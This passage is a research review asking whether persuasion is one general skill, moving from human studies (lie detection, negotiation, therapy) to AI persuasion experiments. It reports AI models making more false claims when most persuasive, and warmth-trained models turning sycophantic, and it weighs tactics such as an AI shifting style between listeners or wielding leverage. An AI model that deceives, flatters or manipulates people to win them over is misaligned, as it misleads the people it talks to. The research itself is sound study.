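This ability is called interpersonal accuracy, which means judging other people's emotions, intentions, traits and truthfulness correctly. *Individual Differences in Interpersonal Accuracy* (Schlegel, Boone and Hall, 2017) examined whether it is one skill or many by combining 622 correlations between pairs of tests, drawn from 103 samples with 13,683 participants. The average correlation was 0.19, so scores on one test account for less than 4% of the variation in scores on another.

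Tests correlated more strongly when they covered similar domains or used similar methods. The psychologist David Kenny (2021) expresses each result as the chance that a good judge on one test is also a good judge on another. The chance is only 53% for judging personality, where one test might cover extraversion and another agreeableness, and 60% for reading emotions. The equivalent figure for two well-known intelligence tests is 94%. These percentages fit a standard conversion in which 50% means no correlation and 100% means a perfect one, so 53% would be a correlation of about 0.06 and 60% a correlation of 0.2. Kenny concludes that some people judge personality better than others, but that the differences are small.

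Poor measurement may explain part of this, because a test that asks people to judge only a few strangers gives unreliable scores. Jaksic and Schlegel (2020), in *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities*, report an average correlation of only 0.09 between judging personality and reading emotions in the meta-analysis. But that average came from three studies, and most of the research on this link asked people to judge one to six strangers.

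Jaksic and Schlegel therefore had 121 people take the Geneva test and judge 30 strangers on eight traits, from either a photograph or 30 seconds of video of a negotiation. Accuracy on a single trait had an average correlation of only 0.11 with reading emotions, but accuracy across all eight traits correlated at 0.33. Even the combined score was noisy, with a reliability of 0.36, and the researchers put the correlation at about 0.5 after correcting for noise. This challenges Kenny's pessimism, but it comes from one modest sample, and the usual margin of error around the uncorrected 0.33 runs from about 0.16 to 0.48. A different score for the same personality judgements, which gives people credit for knowing what a typical person is like, showed no clear link with reading emotions.

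Reading people therefore looks like several loosely related abilities. With correlations this low, the best all-round reader of people would score well below the top scorer on each test. So an AI might gain something by combining the best human abilities even within this one sub-skill.

### Is it just intelligence?

General intelligence is an obvious candidate for a general factor in persuasion, because clever people might be better at reading others, arguing and bargaining. Murphy and Hall (2010), in *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity*, combined 38 samples totaling 2,988 participants and found a correlation of 0.19 between intelligence and skill at reading people.

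A correlation of 0.19 with intelligence is too weak to explain most of the overlap between the abilities involved in reading people. If two tests of reading people each correlated with intelligence at 0.19 and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at about 0.04 (0.19 × 0.19). That is about a fifth of the average overlap that Schlegel and colleagues found. Intelligence may play a larger role with realistic material. *Introducing the Naturalistic Expression Labeling Task (NELT)* reports a correlation of 0.37 between cognitive ability and labelling people's natural expressions, against 0.21 for posed ones. Even at 0.37, intelligence alone would make two such tests correlate at only 0.14.

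The tests may not measure social ability at all. Hendel and Brysbaert (2026), in *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests*, gave 227 adults four emotion tests, along with tests of vocabulary and general knowledge, and asked them about their friendships, social confidence and satisfaction with life. People who did well on one emotion test tended to do well on the others and on vocabulary and general knowledge, but they did not report better social lives. The tests may measure the kind of knowledge that schools reward, or people may be poor judges of their own social skill. Hendel and Brysbaert cite a meta-analysis of 85 studies in which people's ratings of their own ability to read emotions correlated with their test scores at only 0.10.

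None of these studies measured whether people who read others well are more persuasive. *The Impact of Interpersonal Accuracy on Behavioral Outcomes*, a review, notes that much of the research on reading people doesn't directly address real-life outcomes. The review found no particular behaviour that accurate readers share. It suggests that they get on better with others because they adapt to what each person expects. If so, reading people helps a persuader mostly in choosing a style, and would be of little use to someone with only one.

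A persuader has to send signals as well as read them. Kenny describes a review by Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Noah Eisenkraft of 40 studies that measured both how well people read emotions and how readable their own emotions were. Some studies found that good readers were almost always easy to read, and some found nearly the opposite. The average correlation was slightly positive. People who were good at expressing emotions on purpose also tended to be good at reading them, and *Show Me What You Got*, a study of posing facial expressions, gives this correlation as 0.19. There was no link for spontaneous expressions. Deliberate expression is the kind a speaker or negotiator can use, so the positive figure is probably more relevant.

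### Lying and detecting lies

Persuaders need people to believe them, whether or not they are lying. Experiments on lying are a good way to measure whether people are believed, because the researchers know which statements are true. Kenny reports that across 247 studies with 19,801 judges, people correctly classified statements as true or false 54% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

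In *You can't kid a kidder*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2012) tested whether good liars are also good at catching liars. They had 51 people play a competitive game, mostly in groups of five. The players first filled in a survey of their opinions on topics such as banning smoking in public places. On each turn, one player followed a card's instruction to argue for either their real opinion or its opposite for about 20 seconds, and the others judged whether the player meant it. The most believable player and the most accurate judge each won £50. Players who were better at detecting lies also tended to tell lies that were harder to detect, with a correlation of about 0.35. Neither ability was related to empathy, or to intelligence among the 31 players who took an IQ test.

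The same laboratory repeated the experiment with 75 people and found a correlation of 0.47 (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015, *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*). Players with manipulative, callous or self-important personalities were no better than others at lying or at detecting lies. Players who found lying more acceptable lied somewhat better, possibly because they had practised more.

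Wright and colleagues infer that a single ability underlies both lying well and detecting lies, but other evidence makes this doubtful. Two earlier studies without live interaction had found no link between the two skills. More fundamentally, people may hardly differ in how well they detect lies. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* analyses more than 45,000 judgements and attributes less than 0.01% of the variation in accuracy to differences between judges. If nobody is reliably better than anyone else at detecting lies, skill at detection cannot correlate with skill at lying.

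Wright and colleagues could reply that most experiments use recordings, and that skill shows only when people face each other with something at stake. This is possible, but players in their second experiment judged correctly only 51.5% of the time on average, no better than chance. A few of them could still have been good judges. But the two experiments tested only 126 people in total, and the claim would need a replication by another group to be convincing.

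Liars may not differ consistently either. Levine, a communication researcher, proposes that people detect lies with slightly more than 50% accuracy because a small share of people are terrible liars who usually give themselves away, while most people lie fairly well. This is arithmetically plausible, since judges who could always read one speaker in twelve and guessed about the rest would be right about 54% of the time. But *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* includes several statements from each speaker, and in its data some statements are easier to classify than others, but no speakers are consistently easier to classify. Studies with only one statement per speaker can't distinguish an unconvincing statement from an unconvincing person.

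For persuasion, it matters more whether some people seem honest regardless of what they say. Wright and colleagues (2015) cite a meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, which found that people differ most in this general credibility, less in how detectable their lies are, and least in how well they detect lies. General credibility helps any persuader, but it may come more from a person's face and manner than from skill.

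### Bargaining

Negotiation results come in money or points, so researchers can score them without asking anyone's opinion. But each result depends on both negotiators, so someone who gets a good price may be skilled or may have had a weak opponent. To tell which, researchers have each person negotiate with several partners and check whether the same people keep doing well.

Elfenbein and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2008. According to *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*, an article from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, 46% of the variation in scores came from differences between negotiators that persisted across partners. A negotiator's score against one partner would therefore predict their score against another moderately well, with a correlation of roughly 0.46.

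A later experiment had different results. Some negotiators may do well only against certain partners, which is hard to test because two people who have already bargained with each other can't start afresh. In *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018) used twins to get around this. Suppose Ann negotiates with Carl while, elsewhere, Ann's twin negotiates with Carl's twin. If Ann and her twin both do well against everybody, the cause is probably something about them as individuals, but if both do unusually well against Carl and his twin in particular, the cause is the pairing.

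The negotiators were dividing a fixed amount, so one side's gain was the other's loss. Who was paired with whom explained more of the variation in economic results than the individual negotiators did. For how people felt about the negotiation, the individuals explained more than twice as much as the pairing. Twins aren't perfect stand-ins for each other, and the method probably understates both effects. Still, the large pairing effect means that how well someone bargains depends partly on the opponent, so a negotiator who could become the right opponent for each person might have an advantage.

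It is less clear what the consistent winners have in common. *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners* (Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft, 2023) studied groups of four in which everyone negotiated with everyone else, and found that people behaved much the same way with each partner. That consistency could come from having found what works or from repeating a bad habit.

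Researchers disagreed for decades about whether personal traits predict negotiation results. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, combined the available studies and found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits do. But the Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation* describes a study by Elfenbein and others in which only a few traits affected performance, even though each negotiator performed at a similar level from one negotiation to the next. Something stable makes people better or worse at bargaining, and the usual personality tests measure only part of it.

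### Therapists, canvassers and salespeople

Psychotherapists try to change how people think and behave, and clinics keep records of how their clients fare. Baldwin and Imel (2013), in a handbook chapter on therapist effects, estimate that about 5% of the variation in clients' outcomes is due to which therapist they saw. The share is small partly because clients differ so much from one another. A 5% share implies that the clients of a therapist one standard deviation above average improve by about 0.22 standard deviations more than those of an average therapist, a benefit that adds up when a therapist sees hundreds of people.

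In *Therapist effects*, Anderson, Ogles and colleagues (2009) looked for the source of these differences among 25 therapists who had seen 1,141 clients at a university counselling centre. The researchers showed the therapists videos of difficult clients and recorded their responses, which raters scored for qualities including warmth, empathy, verbal fluency and persuasiveness. Therapists with higher scores had clients who improved more. The therapists also filled in Riggio's questionnaire, the Social Skills Inventory, but their scores on it did not explain the differences in outcomes once the researchers accounted for the video scores and the therapists' ages.

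This is probably the best evidence that a measurable interpersonal skill helps people change others in real work. But it comes from only 25 therapists, and a client who feels less depressed has not necessarily been persuaded of anything. The clients also chose to come to therapy, unlike a voter who answers the door to a stranger.

Canvassing is closer to ordinary persuasion, but most canvassing experiments can't identify the best canvassers. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla sent 56 canvassers to talk with 501 voters in Miami, about half of them about prejudice against transgender people and the rest, as a control, about recycling. The conversations about prejudice changed attitudes on average, and the change lasted at least three months. But each canvasser had only four or five of the conversations about prejudice, too few to tell skill from luck.

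As a rough calculation, suppose that differences between voters, along with luck, give the result of a single conversation a standard deviation of 15 pp. If canvassers' true effects differ by only 0.7 pp, the spread between persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for typed conversations, each canvasser would need about 460 conversations before half of the variation in their average results reflected real differences between them. If the spread were 3 pp, 25 conversations would be enough.

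Salespeople have many conversations with customers, and their employers count the results. *Drivers of sales performance* (Verbeke, Dietz and Verwaal, 2011) combined decades of studies and found that two of the best predictors of performance were knowledge relevant to selling and the ability to adapt to different customers. General cognitive ability also helped, but none of these predictors was strong alone. Sales also depend on the product, the territory and the leads a manager assigns, so someone may consistently sell a lot because they have a good territory.

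### Knowing what will persuade

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who persuade for a living know what persuades. They used survey experiments with about 67,000 respondents to measure how much each of 172 campaign messages on 21 political issues persuaded people. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners, such as campaign staff, and more than 21,000 members of the public to predict the results.

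Practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance at predicting how well messages would persuade. The public greatly overestimated the messages' effects, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's.

The test was hard. If most of the messages had similar effects, even an expert would struggle to rank them. The practitioners also had to predict the average reaction of a large public without seeing or hearing anyone respond. A canvasser who would have failed the same test might still notice that a voter had stopped listening, and change the subject.

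Even so, the result is evidence against one kind of all-round persuader. Alexander lists Cummings for strategy, and much of campaign strategy consists of choosing messages. If experienced professionals can hardly tell which messages will work, the strategist's reputation may owe a good deal to luck, or to skills such as organising people and getting attention. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues did not test how well the practitioners could persuade someone themselves, so their data don't show whether good persuaders predict which messages work better than bad persuaders do.

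### Why consistency is not a general factor

Some negotiators and therapists consistently get better results than others. This doesn't show that they have a general gift for influencing people, just as a chess player's repeated wins don't show that the player is good at poker. Repeated success at one task could come from a general persuasive ability or from an ability specific to that task. Telling these explanations apart requires results from the same people on different tasks.

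Consistency does limit how strong a correlation between tasks can look. Suppose a single ability explained every stable difference between people in both bargaining and therapy. A person's score in one negotiation would reflect that ability with a reliability of about 0.46, and one client's progress would reflect it with a reliability of about 0.05. The correlation between the two results could then be no higher than the square root of 0.46 × 0.05, or about 0.15. Researchers running a small study might easily miss a correlation that weak and conclude that the abilities were unrelated. Only averages over many partners and many clients would reveal the connection.

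Several studies come close to testing people on different tasks. Wright and colleagues had the same people lie and detect lies, but both tasks involve deception. The raters in the therapist study scored warmth and persuasiveness separately, but from the same recorded responses, so a halo effect could have raised both scores. Oreg and Sverdlik had the same people debate several partners, which shows whether someone argues consistently across partners but not whether they can also comfort or bargain.

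No published study appears to have had the same persuaders use many styles and measured how far each style moved people. The best available evidence on how sub-skills correlate is indirect and comes from tests of reading people. These tests suggest a correlation of about 0.2 before correcting for noise and perhaps 0.3 to 0.5 after. But they all measure one sub-skill, and bargaining and storytelling presumably have less in common than two ways of reading a face, so 0.3 is a reasonable guess for broad sub-skills, and the true figure could easily be lower. With five sub-skills and a spread of 0.7 percentage points, a system that matched the best human at each would beat the best human overall by about 2.2 percentage points.

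A direct experiment with people would take a lot of time. If the spread within each style were also 0.7 pp, testing one person on five styles would take about 2,300 conversations to get scores that were half signal and half noise. At 14 minutes each, that is more than 500 hours of conversation per persuader.

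## Persuasive styles that weaken each other

Some styles may weaken each other in the listener's mind, however skilled the persuader is. Psychologists and marketing researchers have proposed several such conflicts, though some turn out to come from the persuader's limits instead.

### Warmth and competence

People judge one another largely on warmth, which means friendly and trustworthy intentions, and competence, which includes intelligence and skill. A persuader would like to convey both. In *Downplaying Positive Impressions*, Holoien and Fiske review 2005 experiments in which Judd and colleagues found that a group that seems higher in one can seem lower in the other. Participants who read about two invented groups that differed in competence assumed that the more competent group was colder. When the groups differed in warmth instead, participants assumed that the warmer group was less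 competent. Psychologists call this the compensation effect, and Judd and colleagues also found it when people compared two individuals.

Compensation seems to depend on comparing two targets. When participants judged only one, they tended to see warmth and competence as going together, as a halo effect would predict. There are exceptions. For example, readers of short descriptions have rated a cold, competent person as more competent than a warm, competent one. Still, a persuader in a private conversation usually has no rival present, so compensation probably matters less there than in a televised debate between candidates.

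People nevertheless behave as if they had to choose between seeming warm and seeming competent. Holoien and Fiske asked 71 people to imagine writing to a book club they had just joined, and to pick 12 words for the message from a list of 24. Participants who were told that the club valued friendliness above all picked warmer words than the control group did, but their words also made the writer sound less competent, by 0.56 standard deviations. In a second experiment with 62 people, those who wanted to seem intelligent picked words that were 0.53 standard deviations less warm.

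In two further experiments, students introduced themselves to a supposed chat partner. Those who wanted to seem competent were much less interested than the control group in answering questions that would show their warmth. Students who wanted to seem warm did not reliably avoid questions about their competence. Neither group played down unrelated qualities such as healthiness or interest in politics. *When Being Nice or Being Smart Could Bring You Down* (2018) reports that people applying for a skilled job also emphasised their competence and played down their warmth.

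These experiments recorded what speakers chose to convey, but no listener responded to the speakers. Speakers may not always have needed to choose between warmth and competence, because six of the 24 words, such as "euphoric", conveyed both. Across the whole list, the two ratings tended, if anything, to rise together.

Godfrey and colleagues came closer to measuring how a real audience reacts in a 1986 experiment that Holoien and Fiske describe. Pairs of strangers talked twice, and before the second conversation the researchers asked one person in each pair to try to seem either likeable or competent. Those who tried to seem likeable succeeded, with no significant loss of perceived competence. Those who tried to seem competent came across as less likeable and no more competent. The second result may reflect clumsy technique as much as a conflict between the two impressions in the audience's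 mind, because people who want to seem competent tend to talk about their achievements and control the conversation. A persuader who showed competence by answering a hard question well might not become less likeable.

### Dominance and prestige

Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, studied two routes to influence. Dominance works through fear, because the dominant person can harm others. Prestige works through respect for someone's skill or knowledge. The two might well clash when used on the same listener, since someone who feels threatened has reason to doubt that the other person's advice is meant to help.

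In the main experiment, strangers worked in groups on an exercise called Lost on the Moon. Each person privately ranked 15 items, and then the group agreed on a joint ranking. Afterwards the members rated one another. Ratings of dominance (being intimidating) and prestige (being respected) were almost uncorrelated, at 0.01. Both correlated with perceived influence, at 0.68 for dominance and 0.57 for prestige. But being liked correlated strongly with prestige (0.73) and was almost unrelated to dominance (−0.06).

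The researchers also measured influence by how close the group's ranking came to each member's private one. Dominance and prestige each correlated with this measure at only 0.17. The measure is crude, because someone whose private ranking was typical would seem influential without having changed anyone's mind. Still, the correlations with perceived influence were much higher, which is a reason to be careful with any study that asks people who influenced them.

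When Cheng and colleagues put both dominance and prestige into one statistical model, each still predicted influence. The two therefore seem unrelated rather than opposed, and a persuader could gain by having both. The model can't show whether a listener who already fears someone gives less weight to that person's expertise. The advantage of each route may also depend on whether a man or a woman uses it. *Dominance benefits men and prestige benefits women in social influence* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on a later study in which these differences between men and women evened out over time.

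Dominance depends mostly on the power a persuader holds, such as Bismarck's army. An AI chatting with a stranger has little to threaten them with, but it would have a great deal if it controlled their pay or medical care. Even then, fear mainly makes people comply. Cheng and colleagues expect prestige to move people's actual opinions towards those of the prestigious person, which is closer to what a persuader usually wants.

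### Too many favourable claims

In "When Three Charms but Four Alarms" (2014), the marketing researchers Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson argue that the best number of favourable claims is three. Prus (2014), a consultant who names brands, reports that people saw between one and six positive claims about something such as a shampoo, a breakfast cereal or a politician, and that their impressions were best after three. According to CBIA's *In Marketing Three's a Charm*, people treat three items as a complete set, and a fourth claim suggests that the persuader is trying too hard.

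If suspicion causes the limit, the limit should disappear when people have no reason to be suspicious. Shu and Carlson found no limit when people believed the source did not want to persuade them. People also need enough spare attention to become sceptical. A later paper, *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022), reproduced the effect, but only among people who weren't forming mental images as they read the advertisement.

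Other researchers have not found a peak at three. *15 reasons you should read this article!* describes three experiments by Catapano, Hussein and Tormala. In the largest, 969 people read between one and ten positive reviews of a restaurant by the same reviewer. Ten reviews were about as persuasive as one. Readers who saw ten thought the reviewer was more expert but also more biased, and the two impressions cancelled out. In an experiment with 369 people, nine arguments for an iced coffee produced slightly better attitudes than three, but no more interest in trying it.

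Catapano suggests that suspicion starts when someone gives more arguments than is normal in that setting. Of the people who read the restaurant reviews, 84% expected a reviewer to leave only one review, and on average they thought 3.3 reviews would be too many. The supposed limit of three arguments therefore seems more specific to short advertisements than general to human psychology. In a conversation, the listener may have asked for more reasons, which might partly explain why AI persuaders that make many factual claims still do well.

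The quality of the extra claims matters too. Weaver, Hock and Garcia, in *“Top 10” reasons*, studied lists that government agencies and a non-profit had written to persuade people to stop smoking, vote or exercise. To reach ten, the writers had put mildly strong reasons next to strong ones. Across four studies, the milder reasons made the lists less persuasive. We would expect this if readers average the reasons instead of adding them up. Two reasons worth 9 points each have an average of 9. Adding a third worth 3 raises the total from 18 to 21 but lowers the average to 7.

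A skilled persuader can avoid this mistake by leaving out the weak reasons. Catapano describes an older experiment in which students read either three or nine arguments for a campus policy. Among students affected by the policy, nine strong arguments were more persuasive than three, but nine weak arguments were less persuasive than three. The main constraint may therefore be the number of strong arguments available. If so, a persuader who could find more of them would still benefit.

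### When the listener notices the technique

A compliment from a friend is pleasant, but the same compliment from a salesperson on commission may make a customer more guarded. In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model to explain reactions like this. *An Examination of Mediation* summarises the model as saying that consumers know something about persuaders' tactics and motives, and use this knowledge to decide how to respond. Once a customer recognises flattery as a sales tactic, they interpret the compliment differently, however well the salesperson delivers it.

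Much of the evidence comes from studies of labels that identify sponsored content. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers on such labels. On average, the labels led people to think worse of the brand and the source, find the content less credible, and resist it more. The size and direction of these effects depended on the label's content and timing, and on whether people noticed it.

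A label reveals that someone has paid for a message, which isn't quite the same as exposing a technique. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021) notes that most studies of persuasion knowledge more generally find less favourable reactions, but that their results also vary considerably. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (2025) still calls for better theory to explain the effects.

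Skill can hide a technique up to a point, because good flattery is harder to recognise than bad flattery. But a persuader who combines many techniques gives the listener more chances to spot one, and spotting one can make the listener suspicious of everything else in the conversation. Feigned friendliness loses most of its value once the listener realises that the speaker is trying to win them over, whereas a sound argument remains sound.

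### Charisma that helps only up to a point

*The double-edged sword of leader charisma* (Vergauwe, Wille and colleagues, 2018) explains why very charismatic leaders can get lower ratings than moderately charismatic ones, without assuming that audiences have tired of their charm.

Harvard Business Review's *Too much charisma can make leaders look less effective* (2017) describes three studies covering 800 business leaders and about 7,500 of their superiors, peers and subordinates. The researchers measured charisma with a 56-question personality test. It scored how bold, mischievous, colourful and imaginative each leader was, as Middleton explains in *How much charisma does a leader need?* In the third study, an average of 11 co-workers rated each of the 287 leaders. Rated effectiveness rose with charisma up to a point and then fell.

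The co-workers also rated what the leaders did and how they treated people. Leaders with little charisma did too little strategic work, such as setting a direction, while highly charismatic leaders neglected operational work, the everyday business of getting things done. In the team's analysis, these two shortcomings fully explained the curve. Charisma had no significant relationship with how forceful or enabling leaders were towards others, which counts against the idea that highly charismatic leaders' manner put people off. Among better-adjusted leaders, the decline began at a higher level of charisma. Hogan Assessments, a personality-testing company that published the team's own account, adds that there may be no decline under low stress.

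The conflict therefore seems to come from the leader's temperament. Someone who enjoys grand visions may dislike checking schedules, but an AI that could do both would have no reason to become less charming. The study also measures persuasion only indirectly, because a boss can convince everyone of a plan and still be rated poorly when it goes badly.

### Warmth and reliability in AI models

Warmth and accuracy could also conflict within an AI model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer tone while keeping their content. They then trained five existing models further on the rewritten conversations. This raised the models' error rates by an average of 7.43 percentage points on questions about general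 knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

The last figure matters most for persuasion, because a model that comforts a sad user by agreeing that the Earth is flat has not persuaded the user of anything. This failure, called sycophancy, differs from making false claims to win an argument. It resembles the human habit of softening unwelcome truths for a friend, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn it from human conversations or from raters who prefer a warm answer to a correct one.

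To check whether fine-tuning itself lowered accuracy, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing models to be warm, without further training, also tended to lower accuracy, though less consistently.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source, using one version with warm replies and another with the original replies. The original replies did about as much damage as the warm ones, and sometimes more. One model's score on a mathematics test fell by 27 points with the original replies and by 23 with the warm ones. The researchers attribute the declines to the mismatch between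 casual conversations and test questions.

They then built a smaller training set that resembled the tests. In one version every reply was warm, while in the other the tone suited the task: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong and warm for emotional support. Most of the damage disappeared in both versions. But all three uniformly warm models scored lower than their originals and their varied-tone counterparts on a test of whether models stick to what they believe under pressure. The test has only 125 questions, so the individual gaps are imprecise, but they suggest that constant warmth still makes models less honest.

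The two teams' controls gave conflicting results, perhaps because Shi and colleagues used about ten times as much training data. Either way, the conflict between being kind and being correct doesn't look inevitable. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 small and medium-sized models. The agreeable persona was clearly more sycophantic in some models, but others showed no link or the reverse. All this work used small or older models, and a more capable one might more easily be both kind and correct. That won't necessarily happen without effort, though. Even with a varied tone, the most improved model that Shi and colleagues trained still sided with the user in about 90% of sycophancy tests.

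### Several audiences at once

A style that suits one listener may put off another in the same audience. Swencionis and Fiske, in *Promote up, ingratiate down*, found that people play down their competence to seem warm when they talk to someone of lower status, and play down their warmth to seem competent when they talk to someone of higher status. A manager who speaks to her staff in front of her own boss can't do both. One way to avoid this conflict is to say less, which offends fewer listeners but also gives them less information. Bergsieker, Leslie and colleagues, in *Stereotyping by Omission*, found that as their audience became more public, people describing others increasingly preferred leaving out the negative parts to giving a complete account.

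Private conversations remove the problem as long as they stay private. An AI can be brisk with the boss and gentle with the staff, and neither has to see the other's version. But typed conversations leave exact records. If one person in a thousand posted theirs online, a campaign of a million conversations would produce a thousand public transcripts, which journalists and opponents could compare.

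If people compared what an AI had told each of them, differences in tone would probably cause little trouble, and few people mind if a doctor explains more to one patient than to another. Contradictory promises would cause trouble, as would telling one voter that a policy would raise wages and another that it would hold them down. A persuader that expects people to compare notes can therefore vary its manner fairly freely, but has to keep its claims and commitments consistent. A jury, a committee or a family around one screen doesn't even need to compare notes, because its members hear everything together.

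Switching styles from one person to the next therefore works best when the styles conflict because listeners want different things. An AI can lead with competence for one person and warmth for another, or give ten reasons to someone who enjoys detail and two to someone who doesn't. It can also drop an approach that makes someone suspicious, but it can't make that person forget having noticed it.

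Using a different style with each person doesn't help when one listener needs two things that conflict. A grieving man who believes that a useless treatment would have saved his wife may need both comfort and correction. If the AI only comforts him, he keeps the false belief, and if it corrects him too coldly, he may stop listening. Someone who asks for every reason to support a policy may begin to wonder why the AI has so many. In these cases the persuader has to find a mixture or order of styles that works within a single conversation.

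## Several styles in one conversation

Two large experiments test whether mixing styles helps. The researchers randomly assigned AI models either a single style to use or a description of every style, with freedom to mix them. The combined strategy came second at changing opinions and first at getting signatures on a petition.

### A combined strategy for changing opinions

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025. They recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and had 19 AI models argue for 707 political positions. One position was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. People in the first study who talked with OpenAI's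 GPT-4o still showed about 40% of the original effect a month later.

The models followed one of eight instructions. The plain instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Six others each described one strategy:

- information: lead with facts and evidence that the person probably hasn't heard
- debate: give many kinds of argument and rebut every objection
- norms: show that other people in the person's community agree
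- storytelling: tell a moving story about someone's experience
- moral reframing: connect the position to the person's own moral values
- deep canvassing: ask questions and listen, and offer evidence only after understanding the person's view

Hackenburg and colleagues' eighth instruction described all of these strategies and left the model free to use any or none of them. The table compares each strategy with the plain instruction and gives claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model made in a conversation.

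| Strategy | Difference from plain instruction, all studies (pp) | Difference from plain instruction, third study (pp) | Claims per conversation, third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Combined | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Plain instruction | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
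| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The plain instruction moved people by 8.34 percentage points and the information strategy by 10.60. The information strategy beat the combined strategy by 0.92 points, with a margin of error of about 0.45, so the difference is probably real. The combined strategy's lead over debate was far too small to distinguish from chance. Debate is also a mixture of sorts, since it draws on appeals to authority, fairness, history, cost and common sense.

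On average, the six single strategies did only 0.2 pp better than the plain instruction. Mixing styles was therefore better than picking one at random, but worse than always relying on facts. Mixing also didn't add the styles' full benefits together. A model that got the full benefit of both information and debate would have beaten the plain instruction by about 3.5 pp.

In principle, the combined strategy should have done at least as well as information, because the models could have used information alone. They may have chosen poorly. Their instruction was to mix the strategies they believed were strongest, and the political practitioners whom Broockman, Kalla and colleagues tested were also poor judges of which messages persuade. The styles may also have competed for time, since conversations averaged seven turns and a turn used for a story can't be used for evidence. A longer conversation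 might ease this problem, which is different from two styles clashing in the listener's mind.

Deep canvassing did worst, although when canvassers in Miami used it, it reduced prejudice and the effect lasted at least three months. The strategy puts listening before evidence, so in a short typed conversation a model may run out of turns before it makes its case. People may also care less about feeling heard when the listener is a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues stress that they measured how well these models used the strategies, not how well the strategies work in general. They had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations, and it found that models mostly used their assigned strategy. But a model can follow instructions to tell a story and still tell it badly. If a later AI were much better at listening or storytelling, the ranking of the strategies and the value of mixing them could change.

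A skilled person would probably mix styles differently from an AI model. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth (2026) examined five models in everyday conversations that didn't call for persuasion. The models used persuasive strategies in nearly all of them, mostly logic and numbers, with more appeals to emotion when the subject was mental health. People writing about the same topics on Reddit more often used negative emotion or the testimony of non-experts. The combined strategy in the Levers experiments is therefore the mixture that AI models choose, which may not be the best one.

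Researchers can also study the mixtures of styles that arise in practice. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten strategies, so one conversation could score highly on several. These ratings measure what a model did, which may differ from what it was instructed to do. However, the mixtures are not assigned at random. A model may try more styles on someone who is resisting, which would make mixing look less effective than it is.

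### How much of the effect comes from facts

Strategies that produced more claims tended to change opinions more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the correlation at 0.77, although with so few strategies the true figure could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. On average, each additional claim was associated with a persuasive effect 0.30 percentage points larger. The pattern was similar when the researchers used how much people felt they had learned instead of the number of claims.

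The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. In the third study, models made about 12 claims per conversation with each of the norms, debate and combined strategies, yet the combined strategy was 2.8 percentage points more persuasive than norms. The norms strategy was also less persuasive than the plain instruction, despite producing nearly three times as many claims. Much of the norms strategy is reporting what other people think, which may give people less reason to change their minds than facts about the policy itself.

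In the third study, the combined strategy also did better than its claim density would suggest. It made 9.4 fewer claims than the information strategy, so at 0.30 pp per claim it should have been about 2.8 pp less persuasive, but the difference was only 0.9 pp. Stories, values and listening may have made up for some of the missing facts, or the twentieth claim may add less than the fifth, in which case the other styles contributed nothing. The earlier rounds of conversations don't settle this, because in one of them the combined strategy fell further behind than its claim density predicted. A clearer test would keep the facts the same and vary only whether the AI also told a story or listened first.

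### More persuasion, less accuracy

Many of the additional facts were wrong. The researchers used one AI model to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations and another, with web search, to rate their accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, the second model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Of all the claims, 81% scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

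The third study compared four models, including two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the information strategy first, then the figure for all the other instructions together.

| Model | Persuasive effect (pp) | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.4 / 8.5 | 10.9 / 2.9 | 84% / 90% |
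| Grok-3 | 11.8 / 9.0 | 35.3 / 13.0 | 45% / 73% |
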